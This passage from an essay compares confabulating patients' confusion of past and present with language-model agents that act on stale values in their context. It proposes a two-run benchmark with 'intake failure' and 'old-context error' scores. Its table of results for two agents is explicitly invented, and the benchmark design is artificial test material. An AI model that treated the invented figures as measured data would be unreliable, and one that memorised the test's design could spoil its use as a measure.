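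Rip, however, is not a confabulator. His memory was sound and he was wrong about how much time had passed, so when he learns that he has slept for 20 years, he will stop thinking of the nice day as yesterday. The lawyer received plenty of information of this kind, but it did not help her. Rip is a good model for an agent that resumes work after a long pause and has not observed what changed.

### Knowing when and sensing now

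Schnider draws a related distinction in patients between judging whether a memory belongs to the present, which he attributes to reality filtering, and judging which past episode it comes from. Tests of the ability to identify the past episode do not predict who will act on confabulations. People with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes can be bad at judging which of two things they learned first without taking the past for the present. The psychiatrist could presumably have given the approximate years of her career without concluding that it was over.

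Ptak's results on recollection make the distinction less sharp than Schnider suggests, because remembering the circumstances of an event may be part of how people sense that it is over.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, dates alone helped agents surprisingly little. Qwen3 models decided in their reasoning to check again but then answered without checking in fewer than 0.4% of cases, except for the smallest model, where the figure was 3%. The models seldom considered the time at all, which suggests that the process fails before they decide whether to check.

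But agents do not need an equivalent of a feeling for the present. Siavoshian and colleagues' small model learned to use ordinary written timestamps almost perfectly, and software that compares two dates needs no training. Dates are also very useful for deciding which of two records is newer. A date alone is not enough to conclude that a record is still true, however, so either the model or the software around it has to supply the other premises.

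### If the patients fail to check their memories

If the Toronto group is right that the patients' main problem is not checking what comes to mind, the late choice between old and new values would support the comparison, because strategic retrieval includes a late stage of checking. So would the finding that most of the improvement from Sun and He's program came from having a model review its draft. The patients in Granada also improved when a therapist taught them to think before answering.

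On this view, though, the errors should involve more than time. Gilboa and colleagues' patients also garbled fairy tales. An agent with the same problem should confuse one product with another about as readily as it confuses last week's price with today's.

The evidence is mixed. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B's errors were almost all of one kind: 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. In their dialogues about personal preferences, however, when another variable had come up just before the question, the same model gave that variable's value in 16.5% of cases and an old value in 16.0%. When the dialogue mentioned the old value again near the end, most of the errors were old values. The model's errors seem to depend heavily on which distractions are near the question.

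Neither theory accounts well for cases in which a model recognizes a change but does not apply it, because the check has already produced the right result. A theory of the patients does not need to explain such cases, because the patients do not recognize the change.

### A two-run test for agents

Most existing tests were not designed for this comparison, and a low score can mean either that an agent failed to take in the new information or that it took it in but still relied on the old. The picture test separates the two by subtracting the errors made in the first run. A test for agents could do something similar.

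In a morning session, the agent reads 80 records of an invented company, such as prices, settings and delivery dates, and uses them in small tasks. In an afternoon session, with the morning's text still in its context, it reopens 60 of them in a different order. Of these, 40 have new values and 20 are unchanged. The remaining 20 records have also changed, but the agent sees this only if it decides to check. It then has to place orders or write settings that each depend on one record. At this point it can't reopen the 40 records whose new values it has already read, because a second look would hide the error.

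The control uses the same text with one change, which Guo and colleagues used in one of their experiments. The old values stay in place but appear under other items' names, so they no longer compete with the new ones. The text's length and the position of the new values stay practically the same.

Two scores follow from the 40 records that changed in view of the agent:

Intake failure = share of tasks in the control without the new value

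Old-context error = share of tasks with the old value − the same share in the control

The table gives invented results for two agents.

| Agent | Control: new, old or other value | Competing history: new, old or other value | Intake failure | Old-context error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38, 1, 1 | 24, 15, 1 | 2/40 = 5% | 15/40 − 1/40 = 35% |
| B | 26, 2, 12 | 25, 3, 12 | 14/40 = 35% | 3/40 − 2/40 = 2.5% |

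Both agents complete about 60% of the tasks correctly when there is a competing history, so an ordinary benchmark would give them similar scores. Agent A takes in the new values but then uses the old ones instead, like a confabulating patient. Agent B has trouble with new values even when there are no competing old ones, which is more like plain amnesia. Neither score involves dividing by the number of hits, so it avoids the problem that very low hit rates cause in patients' scores.

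The 20 unchanged records guard against an agent that distrusts everything from the morning. Schnider reports that one patient found the second run of the picture test so suspicious that he rejected every picture. When the examiners told him that correct recognitions would count too, he showed the usual confusion. The 20 records that changed without the agent seeing it would measure how often the agent checks, and errors on them would not count as old-context errors.

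After each wrong order, the examiner would copy the conversation and ask for the current price. An agent that answers correctly has recognized the change but not applied it. The agent should answer in its own words, because a list of options can hide the error. On one set of questions, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate when answering freely and when choosing from a list, but old preferences made up 82% of its wrong free answers and 29% of its wrong choices.

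Further sessions could show whether old-context errors rise from run to run, as the patients' false positives did. But many forms of interference would produce such a rise, so it would be weak evidence of a shared cause. A stricter test would adapt the 20 orientation questions to ask the agent about the date, the user, the current project and what it has already finished. In the patients, temporal context confusion was closely associated with disorientation. If agents with many old-context errors also described the morning's situation when answering these questions, they would have something like the patients' general confusion. If they answered all 20 correctly but still ordered at the morning's prices, their problem would be with individual records.
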